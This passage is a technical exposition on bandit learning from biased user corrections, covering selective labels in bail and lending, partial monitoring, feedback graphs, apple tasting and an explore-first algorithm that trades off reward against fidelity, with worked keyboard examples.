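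Weighting fails completely when the propensity is zero, as it is for errors that nobody notices and for good suggestions, which users have no reason to correct. The lack of corrections for good suggestions does no harm when the learner estimates A's error rate from A's own log, because rounds without errors add nothing to the sum. But B may be wrong in some of the rounds that A got right, and A's log contains no corrections for those rounds. So the learner could not calculate B's error rate from A's corrections, even with exact information about how careful its users were.

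The revealing action avoids these problems because the user then shows the wanted word with probability 1. If a keyboard uses this action in a random 5% of rounds, both factors are known, and those rounds give a fair sample of wanted words.

Yahoo's music service ran a comparable study for three weeks in 2006. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) describes how it collected ratings for a random sample of songs, rather than songs that listeners had chosen to rate. The study had 35,786 participants, and most of the analysis used 5,400 of them who had already rated at least ten songs. Random sampling removed the selection of songs by listeners, but the participants were still self-selected because they had volunteered by clicking on a link.

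### Bail, loans and medical tests

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines data that are missing because of officials' decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if a judge releases them. Anyone who tests a risk-prediction model on past cases therefore has outcomes only for defendants whom judges considered safe enough to release. Lenders likewise observe repayment only on the loans they approve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending model is for applicants in general.

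In medicine, this problem is called verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts, Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose judges receive similar cases, and out of every 100 defendants the most lenient judge releases 90 and a stricter judge releases 70. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the 20 with the highest risk scores from the model. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are on record, so the researcher can compare them with the outcomes of the stricter judge's 70. However, this tests the model only when it is stricter than the lenient judge, and it gives no information about the ten defendants whom that judge detained.

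A keyboard company could try something similar with its most careful users, who correct nearly every error. But careful users may write different kinds of messages from everyone else, and the company can't assign messages to users the way a court assigns cases.

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same asymmetry at a microlending company he advised. When the model would have refused a loan that a loan officer approved, the repayment record showed which decision was right. When the model would have approved a loan that the officer refused, there was no repayment record. As an invented example, suppose a model would approve 70 out of 100 applicants, the officers approved 55 of those 70, and 5 of the 55 defaulted. The 15 refused applicants might all have repaid or all have defaulted. The model's default rate is therefore somewhere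 between 7% and 29%, and collecting more data from the same officers doesn't narrow the range.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), as D'Amour explains, found that a randomised trial can do better when both of its systems make real decisions. Suppose applicants are randomly assigned to loan officers with or without AI advice. Both groups then contain about the same share of people who would repay. If the advised officers approve three more good borrowers per hundred applicants, they must also refuse three fewer good borrowers, even though nobody observes whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

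This doesn't carry over to policies A and B, because it relies on loan approval always revealing the outcome. No ordinary suggestion always reveals the word the user wanted.

Officials may also know things that aren't in the record, such as how a defendant behaved in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can then obtain only a range of possible results. To get a single answer, it has to assume that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts, and that every kind of case had some chance of release.

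Another approach is to fill in the missing labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a model to predict them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds labels for cases on which human decision-makers consistently agree, on the assumption that their agreement suggests they are right. The equivalent for a keyboard would be to treat a suggestion that nobody corrects as good, but then an error that everyone overlooks would be labeled as good in the training data.

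### How retraining changes the next sample

So far we have assumed that the recommendation policies stay fixed. In practice, a company retrains its system on the corrections and then collects new corrections from users of the retrained system, so the bias in one sample affects the next.

In the keyboard example, users correct half of A's errors in unusual messages. Each error might have a 50% chance of being corrected, in which case every kind of error eventually appears in the log. Or users might always correct half of the kinds of error and never notice the other half. Suppose the second is true, and that each retraining halves the errors that users correct and doesn't affect the others.

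| Retrainings | Rounds with a correction | Rounds with an error | Share of errors that users correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 20% | 70% |
| 1 | 7% | 13% | 54% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 7.8% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6.4% | 7% |

After five retrainings, corrections have fallen by 97% but errors have fallen by only 68%, so anyone judging by the correction rate would overestimate the improvement. Errors that nobody corrects still occur in 6% of rounds, and further retraining on corrections will not remove them. The log also becomes less representative as the system improves, because users correct a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

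Retraining can also make a system worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a small lending example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. All applicants would repay, and they fall into two groups, one with 10% of applicants and the other with 90%. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to B. Raising θ increases the predicted probability of repayment for the small group and lowers it for the large group. The lender approves anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

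If the lender could see every outcome, the best fit would be θ = 0, which predicts 50% for everyone and so approves everyone. But a lender who starts with θ slightly above 0 approves only the small group. Everyone in that group repays, so retraining on the approved loans raises θ to its limit. If B is 5, the model now gives the large group a 0.7% chance of repaying, although the applicants have not changed. This estimate persists because the lender never sees that group repay. The example depends on an artificially rigid model. A more flexible one could predict repayment for both groups, but it would still have no data on the group it had been rejecting.

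Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation in which a lender retrained its model 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round. Applicants' credit scores changed in response to the model. The benchmark was a model trained on every applicant's outcome. Training only on accepted applicants produced a model further from this benchmark than their own method did, and adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. A doubly robust estimator, which combines weighting with predicted outcomes, diverged, possibly because a fixed cut-off gives rejected applicants no chance of acceptance.

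Their own method gives each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities, based on similar applicants whom the lender accepted at some point. It then trains the model against roughly the worst case in that range. By the end, the range for rejected applicants ran from about 16% to 24% on average, and the model's loss was close to the benchmark's.

To calculate these ranges, the lender needs to know how much the probability of repayment can differ between similar applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues supplied the correct figure in their main tests, and found that a figure 50% too high or too low hardly changed the loss. But a lender with a fixed cut-off can't learn this figure from accepted applicants alone. In a further test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small set of applicants whom the lender accepted at random, so the method still needs some data that the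 lender's usual rule would not produce.

In lending, the lender's rule selects the sample. Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, study a loop in which users select it, which is closer to the case of corrections. A site shows a score for each item, and each user picks the item with the highest sum of score and personal taste. The user then rates the item, and the site turns the item's average rating into its new score.

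Suppose two hotels have qualities of 0.5 and 0.3. Each guest has a 30% chance of liking each hotel's location, which adds 1 to that hotel's value for them. If the site starts with the true qualities as scores, guests choose the worse hotel only if they like its location and not the other's, so the worse hotel's average rating is 1.3. Everyone else chooses the better hotel, but only 38% of them like its location, so its average rating is 0.88. The site would then rank the worse hotel first.

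Schmit and Riquelme prove that, in such a case, the total loss to users grows in proportion to the number of users for any method whose scores converge to the average rating. This includes standard bandit algorithms that explore carefully, because the bias is in the ratings themselves. If the site had unbiased ratings, the total loss would grow only logarithmically, provided tastes vary enough. People with unusual tastes would then try every item without prompting, so the site would hardly need to explore.

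One remedy they suggest is to ask guests how the hotel compared with their expectations, which cancels out the personal taste that led them to choose it. They haven't tested whether people can answer this reliably, and they note that it doesn't work when a platform relies on implicit feedback, such as clicks. A keyboard normally relies on implicit feedback too, since people type the word they want without rating the suggestion. Unless it interrupts them with questions, it can change the sample only by changing which suggestions it shows.

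## What it costs to find out what users wanted

A keyboard company can get a fair sample of what users want by showing blank suggestion bars, but doing so lowers reward. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm's reward regret, fidelity regret, or both will be of order $T^{2/3}$ or more over $T$ rounds.

Ignoring constants, regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$ reaches 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for the √T regret of an ordinary contextual bandit. Halving the average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds at the $T^{2/3}$ rate, but only four times as many at the √T rate.

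### Two users who are hard to tell apart

The proof uses a small problem with two policies that always choose opposite actions. The *fast policy* earns c more reward per round than the *revealing policy*, but the user shows what they wanted only when the learner uses the revealing policy.

The learner serves one of two users and isn't told which. The *indifferent user* wants each policy's choice half the time. The *leaning user* wants the revealing policy's choice slightly more often, with probability ½ + γ. Both users produce the same rewards, so only what they reveal distinguishes them.

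The right policy depends on the user. With the indifferent user, both policies are equally close to what the user wants, so the fast policy is best because it earns more. With the leaning user, the fast policy's surrogate loss is higher by γ on average. The difference is γ rather than 2γ because the surrogate loss in this problem counts errors in only half of the contexts. If the tolerance ε is smaller than γ, the fast policy breaks the fidelity constraint, and the learner should use the revealing policy.

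Suppose the learner uses the revealing policy for N rounds to probe which user it has. With the indifferent user, these probes reduce total reward by cN. They provide N observations of a choice that is close to 50/50, and the observed share has a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), so the learner cannot reliably detect a γ smaller than about 1/(2√N). If it misses such a γ and settles on the fast policy, it loses γ in fidelity in every remaining round.

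The table shows the results for T = 1,000,000 and c = 0.5.

| Probes | Reward lost with the indifferent user | Smallest detectable γ | Fidelity lost if the learner misses a γ of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05 | 50,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| 170,000 | 85,000 | 0.0012 | 1,000 |

With 100 probes, the learner loses almost no reward but may lose 50,000 in fidelity. With 10,000 probes, the two possible losses are equal. Keeping the reward loss to √T, or 1,000, limits the learner to 2,000 probes, which leaves a possible fidelity loss of 11,000. Reducing that possible loss to 1,000 would raise the reward loss to about 85,000.

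A learner never incurs both losses at once, because they occur with different users. With the leaning user, a learner that stays on the fast policy gets more reward than the best permitted policy, so its reward regret is negative. But it is unknown which user the learner has, so a guarantee has to hold for both.

The calculation also assumes the worst γ for each number of probes. If γ were 0.2, 100 probes would almost always detect it, because the expected result would be four standard deviations from an even split. If γ were 0.0001, the learner would probably miss it, but the mistake would lose at most 100 over the million rounds. So a system whose users have either strong preferences or almost none could do much better than the bound.

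### The proof

A learner can decide how many probes to make as it goes, for example by probing a few times and continuing only if the results look suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues' proof covers such learners by letting N be the *expected* number of probes with the indifferent user. It then compares what happens with that user and with the leaning user.

1. The proof measures how different the two users' data are by their relative entropy, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Each probe contributes about 2γ², and the other rounds contribute nothing, so the total is about 2γ²N.
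2. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can differ between the two users by at most the square root of half the relative entropy, which is γ√N. The expected number of probes with the leaning user is therefore at most N + Tγ√N.
3. Now set γ = 1/(2√N). The expected number of probes with the leaning user is then at most N + T/2, so the learner uses the fast policy in at least T/2 − N rounds.
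4. Each of those rounds adds γ to the fidelity regret, which gives

$$\text{fidelity regret} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt N}\left(\frac{T}{2} - N\right)$$

For 10,000 probes in a million rounds, the right-hand side is 2,450. This is about half the 5,000 in the table, because the proof allows for a learner that sometimes recognises the leaning user.

If R is the learner's reward regret with the indifferent user, then R = cN. Substituting N = R/c, and assuming that N is small compared with T, gives

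$$\text{fidelity regret} \;\ge\; \text{about}\;\; \frac{T}{4}\sqrt{\frac{c}{R}}$$

If the reward regret R is of order √T, the fidelity regret is at least of order $T^{3/4}$. Giving up more reward on probes reduces the fidelity regret only in proportion to 1/√R, so halving it takes four times the reward regret. The two regrets are of the same order at $T^{2/3}$. An algorithm that explores first and then optimises reward and fidelity together achieves this limit.

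### A discrepancy between the theorem and its proof

In the main text of the paper, Theorem 1 states the trade-off with the two regrets exchanged. Leaving out constants, the two versions are:

$$\text{Theorem 1:}\quad \text{reward regret} \ge \frac{T}{\sqrt{\text{fidelity regret}}}$$

$$\text{Appendix:}\quad \text{fidelity regret} \ge \frac{T}{\sqrt{\text{reward regret}}}$$

They agree if both regrets are of order $T^{2/3}$, but not elsewhere.

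| Order of fidelity regret | Least reward regret by Theorem 1 | Least reward regret by the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T$ |
| $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{5/8}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |

The difference matters to anyone who cares more about one objective than the other. Based on Theorem 1, a developer who wanted to hold fidelity regret to order √T would expect to lose reward of order $T^{3/4}$. According to the appendix, the loss can grow in proportion to T, in which case the learner never stops giving up reward to get information.

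The two-user problem doesn't prove the version in Theorem 1. A learner that never probes has no reward regret with the indifferent user, whereas Theorem 1 requires reward regret of at least order √T on some problem. That version may still be true, and one could probably prove it with a reversed example, in which a policy lowers fidelity and the learner can discover the policy's reward only by using it. The appendix doesn't contain such an example.

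Theorem 1 also caps its bound at Tε, where ε is the tolerance. The appendix includes this cap in its last line but doesn't derive it. With ε = 0, the cap would reduce the bound to zero, even though the argument about the two users still works in that case. None of this affects the main conclusion, because the appendix shows that the two regrets cannot both grow more slowly than $T^{2/3}$.

### The price of information in partial monitoring

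The exponent 2/3 appeared before the work on user corrections, in partial monitoring, a general model of learning in which the learner may not see its own losses. In each round, the learner picks an action while an opponent picks an outcome. Two tables, which the learner knows in advance, give the loss and the feedback for every combination of action and outcome. The learner sees only the feedback, and its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight.

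*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) illustrates the model with a simplified spam filter. For each email, the filter can guess "spam", guess "not spam" or answer "don't know". A wrong guess incurs a loss of 1 and a right guess incurs none, but neither produces feedback. Answering "don't know" reveals the correct label and incurs a loss of q, whether or not the email is spam.

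The regret depends on whether q is above or below ½. Suppose q = 0.8 and about half of all emails are spam. Either guess then has an average loss of about 0.5, so each "don't know" loses 0.3 more than a guess. In a million emails, answering "don't know" 10,000 times would add about 3,000 to the loss, and the filter would still be unable to detect that the share of spam was half a percentage point away from 50%. If it then guessed the wrong way for the remaining emails, it would lose another 10,000 or so. This is the same trade-off as with the two users, and the regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$.

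If q = 0.3, then "don't know" is the best answer when half the emails are spam, because its loss is lower than the expected loss of a guess. Guessing "spam" becomes better only when more than 70% of emails are spam. Around 70%, "spam" and "don't know" have almost the same expected loss, and one of them reveals the label. The filter can therefore collect labels where they are needed with little extra loss, and its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

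Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that every partial monitoring game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes.

| Class | Growth of regret | Version of the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | Asking is free |
| Easy | √T | Asking costs ½ or less |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | Asking costs more than ½ |
| Hopeless | T | The filter cannot ask |

In general, the difficulty of a game depends on how the learner can compare pairs of actions it may have to choose between. Two actions are neighbours if they tie for best at some mix of outcomes and a small change in the mix can make either one better than the other. The game is easy if the learner can compare every pair of neighbours using only actions that also tie for best at that mix. It is hard if the learner can compare some pair only by using a worse action. It is hopeless if no combination of actions lets the learner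 compare some pair.

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the classes by how much extra loss the learner takes on to get information, which is small in an easy game and large in a hard one. The extra loss is measured against the best action, so an action with a loss of 0.3 can be only slightly worse than the best action in one game and much worse in another.

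Researchers took 17 years to complete this classification. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer introduced finite partial monitoring in 2001 and showed that regret is at most about $T^{3/4}$ in every game that isn't hopeless. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reduced this bound to $T^{2/3}$. They also showed that no algorithm can do better in a version of the spam filter where asking for a label incurs the same loss as a wrong guess.

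*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) then showed that almost all games with two outcomes fall into the four classes. It left out "degenerate" games, in which an informative action can tie for best but never be the only best action. The spam filter is degenerate when q is ½, because "don't know" then matches the two guesses only if exactly half of the emails are spam. Lattimore and Szepesvári classified such games, and this one is easy. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) found the same four rates, up to logarithmic factors, in games whose losses depend linearly on an unknown parameter.

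### Feedback graphs with hidden losses

Alon and colleagues make a similar distinction in their theorem about feedback graphs, whose arrows show which losses each action reveals. An action is *strongly observable* if it reveals its own loss or if every other action reveals it. It is *weakly observable* if neither condition holds but at least one action reveals its loss. The best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ if all actions are strongly observable, and of order $T^{2/3}$ if all are observable but at least one is only weakly so.

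The proof of the slower rate resembles the argument about the two users. Every informative action has the maximum loss of 1. Among the actions whose losses are hidden, one is better than the rest by a small gap g. Finding it takes about 1/g² uses of an informative action, and each use adds a constant amount to the learner's loss. A learner that doesn't find the better action loses g per round, or gT over T rounds. The learner therefore loses about the smaller of 1/g² and gT, which is largest when the two are equal, at $g = T^{-1/3}$. For a million rounds, that gap is 0.01 and both amounts are 10,000.

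A learner that cannot see its own loss can sometimes still learn quickly. In one of Alon and colleagues' examples, a police officer picks one of K places to stand each day and later receives a report of all the crimes that occurred. The officer cannot know whether a crime would have happened where they stood, since a criminal who saw them would have left. Standing anywhere else would reveal it, so the officer learns about each place while trying the others, and the regret is still of order √T. The slower rate arises only if the learner has to choose a particular, possibly bad, action to see a loss.

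The number of actions hardly affects the $T^{2/3}$ regret rate if a single known action reveals every loss, because the regret depends on the smallest number of actions that together reveal all the weakly observable losses. A blank suggestion bar reveals them all at once, so a keyboard with 1,000 candidate words needs about as many blank bars as one with ten, apart from logarithmic factors.

This holds only if the learner knows which action is revealing. Alon and colleagues also consider a case in which the revealing action can change every round and the learner finds out which it was only afterwards. Regret is then of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which is ten times as large for 1,000 actions. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the learner always knows the revealing action. That is reasonable for a keyboard, but less so for a shopping site that has to guess which search results would make a shopper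 type a more specific query.

Adding contexts doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (2023) gives a regret bound for contextual problems with weakly observable graphs, also with exponent 2/3. *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (2026) still gives $T^{2/3}$ as the best possible rate without contexts, and aims to reduce computation.

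### Apple tasting, where the informative action is a contender

A real spam filter can often learn without asking the user a separate question. If it delivers an email to the inbox, the user sees it and can mark it as junk. If it moves the email to the spam folder, the user will probably never check. The filter usually learns the correct label only when it has predicted that an email is legitimate.

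This problem is a form of apple tasting, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied in 2000. The learner makes a mistake if it tastes a rotten apple or discards a good one, and it can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

Antos and colleagues classify the two-action version as easy, with regret of order √T. Suppose 50.5% of all emails are junk and the filter treats every email alike. The average loss is then 0.505 for delivering an email and 0.495 for discarding it. If the filter delivers 10,000 emails to learn which action is better, the expected loss is only 100 more than from discarding them all. In the hard version, the same number of observations added 3,000. Each delivery adds a large loss only if the gap between the two actions is large, and then the filter needs few observations to detect it.

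By this reasoning, the problem with the two users would also be easy if fidelity were the only objective, because the revealing policy is one of the two contenders. Each probe would then lose at most γ, so 10,000 probes with γ = 0.005 would lose at most 50. But when the two policies are almost tied on fidelity, they still differ by c in reward, and the learner loses that full amount on each probe, however small the fidelity difference it is trying to detect. The $T^{2/3}$ rate therefore comes from having two objectives as well as from missing feedback.

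### What recent work on apple tasting has found

In these simple games, the learner competes with the best single action. But a useful spam filter needs a rule for choosing an action based on each email. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) study how well a learner can compete with the best rule in a given class. They first assume that some rule in the class is always right. The expected number of mistakes over T rounds then stays below a constant, grows as √T or grows as T, depending on the class.

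Two classes can have different rates even if swapping "good" and "bad" turns one into the other. Suppose apples come in a huge number of recognisable kinds, and all but one are good. The learner can taste everything until it finds a rotten apple and then avoid that kind, so it makes at most one mistake. If all kinds but one are rotten, most tastings are mistakes, but a learner that never tastes may keep discarding the one good kind.

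A sensible compromise is to taste a kind of apple only after it has turned up √T times. Over 10,000 rounds, that threshold is 100, and at most 100 kinds can reach it, so the learner tastes at most 100 rotten apples. It also discards at most 100 good ones before it first tastes the good kind. It therefore makes at most 200 mistakes, or 2√T. If the learner saw every label, it would make at most one mistake in either class, so the difference comes entirely from the feedback.

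When no rule is perfect, Raman and colleagues measure regret against the best rule in the class. They show that this regret still grows as √T, up to a logarithmic factor, for every class that is learnable with full feedback. This answers a question that Helmbold and his co-authors left open.

Those results are for learners that make some of their choices at random. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, show that a learner can also manage without randomness, but it can make many more mistakes when no rule is always right. If some rule is always right, a deterministic learner makes at most about √(T log T) mistakes. If the best rule makes k mistakes, then for classes with the middle rate, a randomised learner makes on the order of k + √T mistakes and a deterministic one on the order of √(kT) + √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. With T = 10,000 and k = 100, these are about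 200 and 1,100.

One reason for the gap is that an opponent can predict a deterministic learner's choices and cause mistakes in the cases it won't check. Unusual requests from ordinary users may also cluster in cases that a fixed rule leaves unchecked, even though those users aren't trying to cause mistakes. Some random checking protects against this.

In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) connects apple tasting to systems that offer several suggestions at once. In one of her examples, a messaging app offers a set of emojis, which is correct if it includes the emoji the user picks and none that would be inappropriate in that conversation. The app sees which emoji the user picked but not whether the others were appropriate, so errors again stay hidden when the user says nothing. Kosoy finds the same three rates for the number of mistakes (constant, √T and T, up to logarithmic factors)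 and shows how to translate any apple-tasting problem into one of this kind without changing the best achievable number of mistakes.

In all of this work, the learner has to take cases in the order they arrive. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the order, as a company does when it decides which applicants to interview first. If some rule is always right, there are four possible rates for n cases in this setting: constant, growing but at most logarithmic, about √n, and n.

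A learner can make far fewer mistakes if it chooses the order of the examples. Suppose every apple has a ripeness score, and an apple is good if its score is above some unknown threshold. If someone else picks the order, they can keep presenting apples whose scores the learner can't yet classify, and the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to n. A learner that picks the order can start with the ripest apple, work down until it reaches a bad one, and discard the rest, making only one mistake. A keyboard can't do this, because it has to make suggestions in whatever order people type.

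## Exploring first, then optimising reward and fidelity together

Explore First, Blend Optimally (EFBO) is Agarwal and colleagues' first algorithm, and it reaches the $T^{2/3}$ limit. It gathers data for a fixed number of rounds, computes a policy from the data, and follows that policy in every remaining round.

### Four batches of data

The exploration phase lasts 4T₀ rounds, where the developer chooses T₀ in advance. It has four equal batches.

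| Rounds | Action | What the data are for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to T₀ | Random | Estimating each policy's reward |
| T₀ + 1 to 2T₀ | Revealing | Estimating each policy's surrogate loss, for the fidelity constraint |
| 2T₀ + 1 to 3T₀ | Revealing | Improving the reward estimates |
| 3T₀ + 1 to 4T₀ | Random | Deciding how far to trust that improvement |

On a keyboard, a random action is a word drawn at random from the K candidates, and the revealing action is a blank suggestion bar.

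The first batch gives an estimate of every policy's expected reward:

$$\hat R(\pi) = \frac{K}{T_0}\sum_{t \in M(\pi)} r_t$$

Here M(π) is the set of rounds in the batch in which the random word matched the one the policy would have suggested. On average, one round in K matches, so the formula multiplies by K to compensate.

The second batch gives an estimate of how far each policy's surrogate loss exceeds the lowest in the class:

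$$\hat F(\pi) = \frac{1}{T_0}\Big[\sum_{t=T_0+1}^{2T_0} \Delta(\pi(x_t), \bar a(x_t); x_t) \;-\; \min_{\pi'\in\Pi}\sum_{t=T_0+1}^{2T_0} \Delta(\pi'(x_t), \bar a(x_t); x_t)\Big]$$

Here the learner can compare the typed word with any suggestion, so it can use every round to estimate every policy's loss. With 16 candidate words and T₀ = 10,000, it estimates a policy's reward from about 625 rounds but its loss from all 10,000. In the worst case, exploring with random actions takes K times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy.

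### Using typed words as a guess at the reward

EFBO uses the third batch to make the reward estimates less noisy. If words that are close to what the user wanted also tend to earn high rewards, then 1 − Δ is a reasonable guess at the reward, and a revealing round supplies this guess for all K actions at once. EFBO therefore blends the two sources, with a weight μ between 0 and 1 on the real rewards:

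$$\hat R_\mu(\pi) = \mu\,\hat R(\pi) + (1-\mu)\,\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t=2T_0+1}^{3T_0}\big(1-\Delta(\pi(x_t), \bar a(x_t); x_t)\big)$$

EFBO uses the guess without assuming that it is right. It still needs two criteria, because a typed word doesn't show how much time another word would have saved. It computes a solution for each of several values of μ and later uses real rewards to choose between them. The developer can also replace 1 − Δ with another known function of the surrogate loss that tracks reward better.

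The idea comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on starting a bandit learner from expert labels. Their learner shows a random action in a small share of rounds. It repeatedly trains several policies, each with a different weighting of expert labels against user feedback, and follows the policy whose weighting has done best on the feedback so far. If experts and users agree perfectly, one label is worth about K/p rounds of feedback, where K is the number of actions and p is the share of random rounds. Most of their tests use p = 1.25%, so with 16 actions one label would be worth about 1,280 rounds.

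Zhang and colleagues tested this on 524 classification datasets, which they turned into bandit problems by telling the learner only whether the class it picked was right. They also corrupted some of the expert labels. When the labels were all correct, a policy trained on the labels alone, with no exploration, was the hardest method to beat. When every label was shifted to the next class, ignoring the labels worked best, and blending did slightly worse. When a quarter of the labels were shifted, blending beat every alternative. Blending also did best overall across ten kinds and levels of corruption.

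These results support blending in general, but they don't test EFBO. Zhang and colleagues' labels are available before the learner interacts with any users, whereas EFBO gives up a round's reward for each label. Their learner also has no fidelity constraint.

### Enforcing the tolerance with a penalty

For each μ, EFBO has to find the policy with the highest blended reward among those within the tolerance ε. Checking every policy is impractical if the class is large. Agarwal and colleagues instead assume an optimisation oracle, a procedure that takes a list of contexts with a score for each action and returns the policy with the highest total score. Training a classifier is a practical approximation. But the oracle can't handle a constraint directly, so EFBO turns the constraint into a penalty:

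$$\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi, \lambda) = \hat R_\mu(\pi) - \lambda\big(\hat F(\pi) - \epsilon\big)$$

(The formula in the main text omits ε, but the proof includes it.) This is called a Lagrangian, and λ sets how heavily excess surrogate loss is penalised. EFBO finds a good λ by simulating a game between two players on the data already collected. The first player calls the oracle to find the policy with the highest penalised reward at the current λ. The second player then raises λ if that policy exceeded the tolerance and lowers it otherwise, by multiplying it by a factor above or below 1. After S turns, EFBO averages all the policies chosen, meaning it picks one of them at random in each later round.

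The three keyboard policies from the first example show how this works. Ignoring estimation errors, and with μ = 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, they look like this:

| Policy | Reward | Excess loss | Penalised reward at λ = 0.5 | Penalised reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.435 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.40 |

When the penalty weight on excess loss is 0.5, the policy player picks A, which exceeds the tolerance, so the weight rises. At a weight of 1 it picks B, which is within the tolerance, so the weight falls. The weight settles around 0.62, where A and B are equally good, and the average policy becomes a mixture of about 23% A and 77% B. This mixture has an excess loss of exactly 0.05 and a reward of 0.438, which is better than B's 0.42.

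The mixture meets the constraint only on average, since in 23% of rounds the keyboard uses a policy that would not be allowed alone. Compared with B, the best permitted single policy, the mixture has a reward regret of about −18,500 but a fidelity regret of 30,000 over a million rounds, and both grow in magnitude in proportion to T. Agarwal and colleagues' fidelity guarantee allows for this fidelity regret because it includes a term of ε per round. EFBO therefore keeps the loss close to the permitted limit, but when the best policy stays well inside that limit, EFBO matches it only if ε is small. Over a million rounds, ε would have to be at most about 0.01 for the ε terms to total no more than $T^{2/3}$.

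The penalty weight for exceeding the tolerance also has a maximum, B, which the theory sets to T/T₀. With T = 1,000,000 rounds and T₀ = 10,000, B is 100. At that weight, exceeding the tolerance by 0.01 would subtract one unit of reward, the most any policy could gain in a round.

### Choosing the weight on fresh data

EFBO now has one mixture of policies for each value of μ. Agarwal and colleagues show that about 2 log₂ T values are enough, which is about 40 for a million rounds. EFBO estimates each mixture's reward from the random actions in the fourth batch and keeps the best one.

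It can't reuse the first batch for this. EFBO chose the mixture for μ = 1 because it had the highest estimated reward on that batch, so it would rank first there even if much of its apparent advantage were luck. Zhang and colleagues' learner doesn't need a separate batch because it tests each policy on a new round before training on that round.

After the fourth batch, EFBO uses the winning mixture until the end and learns nothing more.

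### When blending helps

How much the third batch helps depends on how similar the two signals are. Agarwal and colleagues adapt a definition from Zhang and colleagues. Fidelity and reward are (α, d)-similar if, for every policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(\pi)] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta(\pi^*)] \;\ge\; \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[r(\pi^*)] - \mathbb{E}[r(\pi)]\big) - d$$

where π* is the best permitted policy. In words, a policy that earns much less than π* must also be noticeably further from what users wanted. A larger α and a smaller d mean that the signals agree better. The condition is one-sided, so a policy that earns more than π* and has a higher loss doesn't count against similarity.

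In the keyboard example, π* is B, and C is the only difficult case. C earns 0.07 less than B but is 0.02 closer to users' wishes. With α = 1, the condition holds for C if d is at least 0.09.

Zhang and colleagues' corrupted labels show what the two numbers mean. Replacing a share p of the labels with random ones makes them (1 − p, 0)-similar to the truth. The right policies still score better, but the differences between policies look smaller. Shifting a share p to the next class makes the labels (1, 2p)-similar, because the wrong policy may then score best.

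The effect on EFBO follows in one step. Let ρ be the reward that a policy loses compared with π*, and let φ be its extra surrogate loss. If EFBO's estimates are accurate enough to guarantee that μρ + (1 − μ)φ is at most some error e, then substituting φ ≥ αρ − d gives

$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{e + (1-\mu)d}{\mu + \alpha(1-\mu)}$$

A lower μ reduces e, because the blend relies less on noisy rewards, but it increases the influence of the disagreement d. The noise in the blend is at most about $\sqrt{(\mu^2K + (1-\mu)^2)/T_0}$. The table shows the resulting bounds on ρ for K = 16, T₀ = 10,000 and α = 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

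| Weight on real rewards, μ | Noise | Bound if d = 0.001 | Bound if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.013 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.51 |

Reducing μ from 1 to 0.25 cuts the bound to about a third if the signals are well aligned, but only a μ close to 1 is safe if they are badly misaligned. EFBO does not take α or d as inputs and finds a suitable weight from the fourth batch.

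### How long to explore

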